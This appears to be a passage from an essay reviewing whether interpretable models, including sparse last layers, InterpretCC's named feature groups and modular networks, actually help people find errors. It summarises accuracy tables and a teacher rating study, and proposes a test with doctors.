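Looking inside a model can still help people who are searching for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves chose the odd apartments after seeing from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms. Wong and colleagues found a fault in a similar way in Debiased-BERT, a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of a religion or nationality as a sign of toxicity. When they replaced its dense last layer with a sparse one, they saw that the model treated such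 words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse version had classified correctly changed its answer 74.4% of the time. The standard version with the dense layer also classified 62.2% of these altered comments as non-toxic, so the fault wasn't just a product of the new layer.

Wong and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of a sparse network's errors on ImageNet. They also showed Mechanical Turk workers misclassified images with two features, one that had counted most towards the wrong class and one that had counted most towards the right class, but no class names. This task was easier than noticing the errors. Workers found the wrong class's feature in the image in 71% of cases and considered it the better match in 60%. For randomly chosen features, the figures were 17% and 11%.

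People could therefore see what had misled the network once someone pointed out the error. The study doesn't show whether they would have spotted the error among correct classifications, and it didn't include the dense layer for comparison.

### InterpretCC: choosing among named groups

InterpretCC is closer to CRESPR's claim because it works with subgroups of input features. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, applied it to several tasks, including predicting from students' early activity whether they would pass an online course. The version with groups works as follows:

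1. Before training, people or a language model sort the features into named groups, with each feature in one group. For the courses, 45 measures of behaviour went into groups such as effort, regularity and proactivity.
2. For each student, a gating network reads all the features and gives every group a score.
3. Groups whose score is below a threshold get a weight of 0. (During training, all groups keep some weight, so the network can learn from each of them.)
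4. Each remaining group has its own sub-network, which sees only that group's features and makes a prediction.
5. The output is the weighted sum of these predictions.

With G for the weights, f for the sub-networks and s for the features in each group, this is

output = G₁(x)·f₁(s₁) + … + G_K(x)·f_K(s_K)

Suppose the proactivity group has a weight of 0.75 and its sub-network predicts a 0.8 risk of failing, while the effort group has a weight of 0.25 and its sub-network predicts a 0.4 risk. If all other groups are off, the output is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

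On this basis, the developers want to tell a teacher which groups mattered and that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction". The quoted claim is true of the sub-networks but not of the whole model, because each weight G(x) depends on all the features. If a student starts watching more videos, the gate may switch on the effort group and change the prediction. The effort features therefore influenced the original prediction by helping to keep their group off.

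InterpretCC seems to lose little accuracy. The table compares it with an ordinary network on each task and also shows feature gating, a version that selects single features instead of groups. The figures are averages over three training runs, and for the courses, passing and failing students count equally.

| Task | Ordinary network | Single features | Named groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course on signal processing | 82.8% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
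| Course on geomatics | 73.0% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| Course on water treatment | 73.9% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| Course on African cities | 74.9% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Breast cancer | 89.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Film reviews | 91.1% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| Artificial data | 86.7% | 89.5% | 89.5% |

The course results for named groups slightly overstate accuracy, because they show the best of three ways of grouping the features, and the best one differed between courses. Using the same way for all four courses would give an average accuracy of 75%, 77% or 78%, depending on the grouping, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. So grouping doesn't reduce accuracy much here, but it probably doesn't improve it much either.

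### What the teachers preferred

Swamy and colleagues showed 56 teachers predictions for four students on the signal processing course. Each prediction came with explanations from both versions of InterpretCC, a neural additive model, and SENN, a network that forms its own concepts from the features. The teachers rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The overall score gives more weight to the criteria that the teachers considered important.

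| Criterion | Single features | Named groups | SENN | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Helps to judge whether to trust the model | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Helps to give the student feedback | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Has enough detail | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Has no unnecessary detail | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
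| Overall | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.20 |

The version with single features clearly did best. Named groups, the closest thing to CRESPR's subgroups, did about as well overall as SENN. The teachers found them concise but short on detail.

The way the explanations were presented may have affected the ratings, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. One InterpretCC explanation was a simple chart of two features over four weeks, while SENN's showed the importance of 180 values for each of five concepts.

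The chart for named groups is also flawed because it shows the average of the group's features, which isn't what the sub-network computes. Proactivity, for example, combines how many videos a student watches ahead of schedule with how long the student waits before watching new lectures. If a student improves on both, the first measure might rise from 0.2 to 0.8 while the second falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Unless the calculation reverses one of them, the average stays at 0.5 and the line stays flat, even though the sub-network's prediction could change completely.

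Teachers in the study weren't asked to predict what a model would do with another student, or shown whether the students had really passed. The study is evidence about which explanations teachers like, but not about whether they would notice a wrong prediction.

### Why a tidy diagram can hide a mistake

People may prefer a small diagram because it takes less time to read and seems to give a complete reason. But a model's mistakes often come from something it ignores, which a small diagram also leaves out. For example, the apartment formula did not include the unusual ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

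The patient described earlier had a normal temperature and white cell count but a pulse higher than the blood pressure, a possible sign of shock. From the drawing of the small hospital network, a doctor would expect the "infection" and "circulation" modules to be at 0 and the network to send the patient home, which it does. The doctor likes the drawing and has predicted the decision correctly, but might be less likely to notice the danger than someone who saw only the four measurements, because two modules at 0 look reassuring.

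Asking doctors for their own judgement before they see the diagram could help, as it seems to have done in the third apartment experiment. A separate warning about unusual patients might also help.

### Sparse circuits and modular networks

Two searches of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests people on sparse circuits or modular networks, though they could have missed one published elsewhere. Gao and colleagues interpreted their circuits themselves, so the readers were experts who had built the models. The 2025 study *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* reports that moderate pruning improved the explanations of an image classifier, but it evaluates them by their sparsity, faithfulness and coherence, not by what people could do with them.

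Some recent studies involve people, but not sparse weights or modules. *FaCT* (2025) surveyed 38 people about how interpretable a network's concepts looked, which again measures impressions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) initially had 21 participants, who described what activated two features of a sparse autoencoder and predicted the features' values on other images. The researchers limited the study to two features because even these took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 2,300 hours for the 11,000 nodes in an average circuit from Zhang's dense network.

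*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing whether people can predict a model's behaviour and find the causes of its errors, but notes that such studies are usually expensive. It also warns that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in the subject, such as doctors, or the other way round.

Language models are a cheaper substitute for human readers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used them to score interpretability, and it describes its circuits, which typically have about 12 units, as human-readable. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation, so a high score may reflect how much the language model already knows about the task.

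A study of a modular medical classifier could vary how correct the explanations are, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did. Its participants predicted a classifier's answers from heatmaps that matched the truly relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. In the medical study, some doctors would get a correct drawing of the modules, some a drawing with measurements in the wrong modules, and some no drawing. Those given a drawing would rate it. All the doctors would then predict how the output changes when one measurement changes, and decide which of a series of diagnoses to overrule, without knowing which were wrong. If doctors rate the wrong drawing as highly as the correct one, their ratings don't measure whether they understand the classifier.
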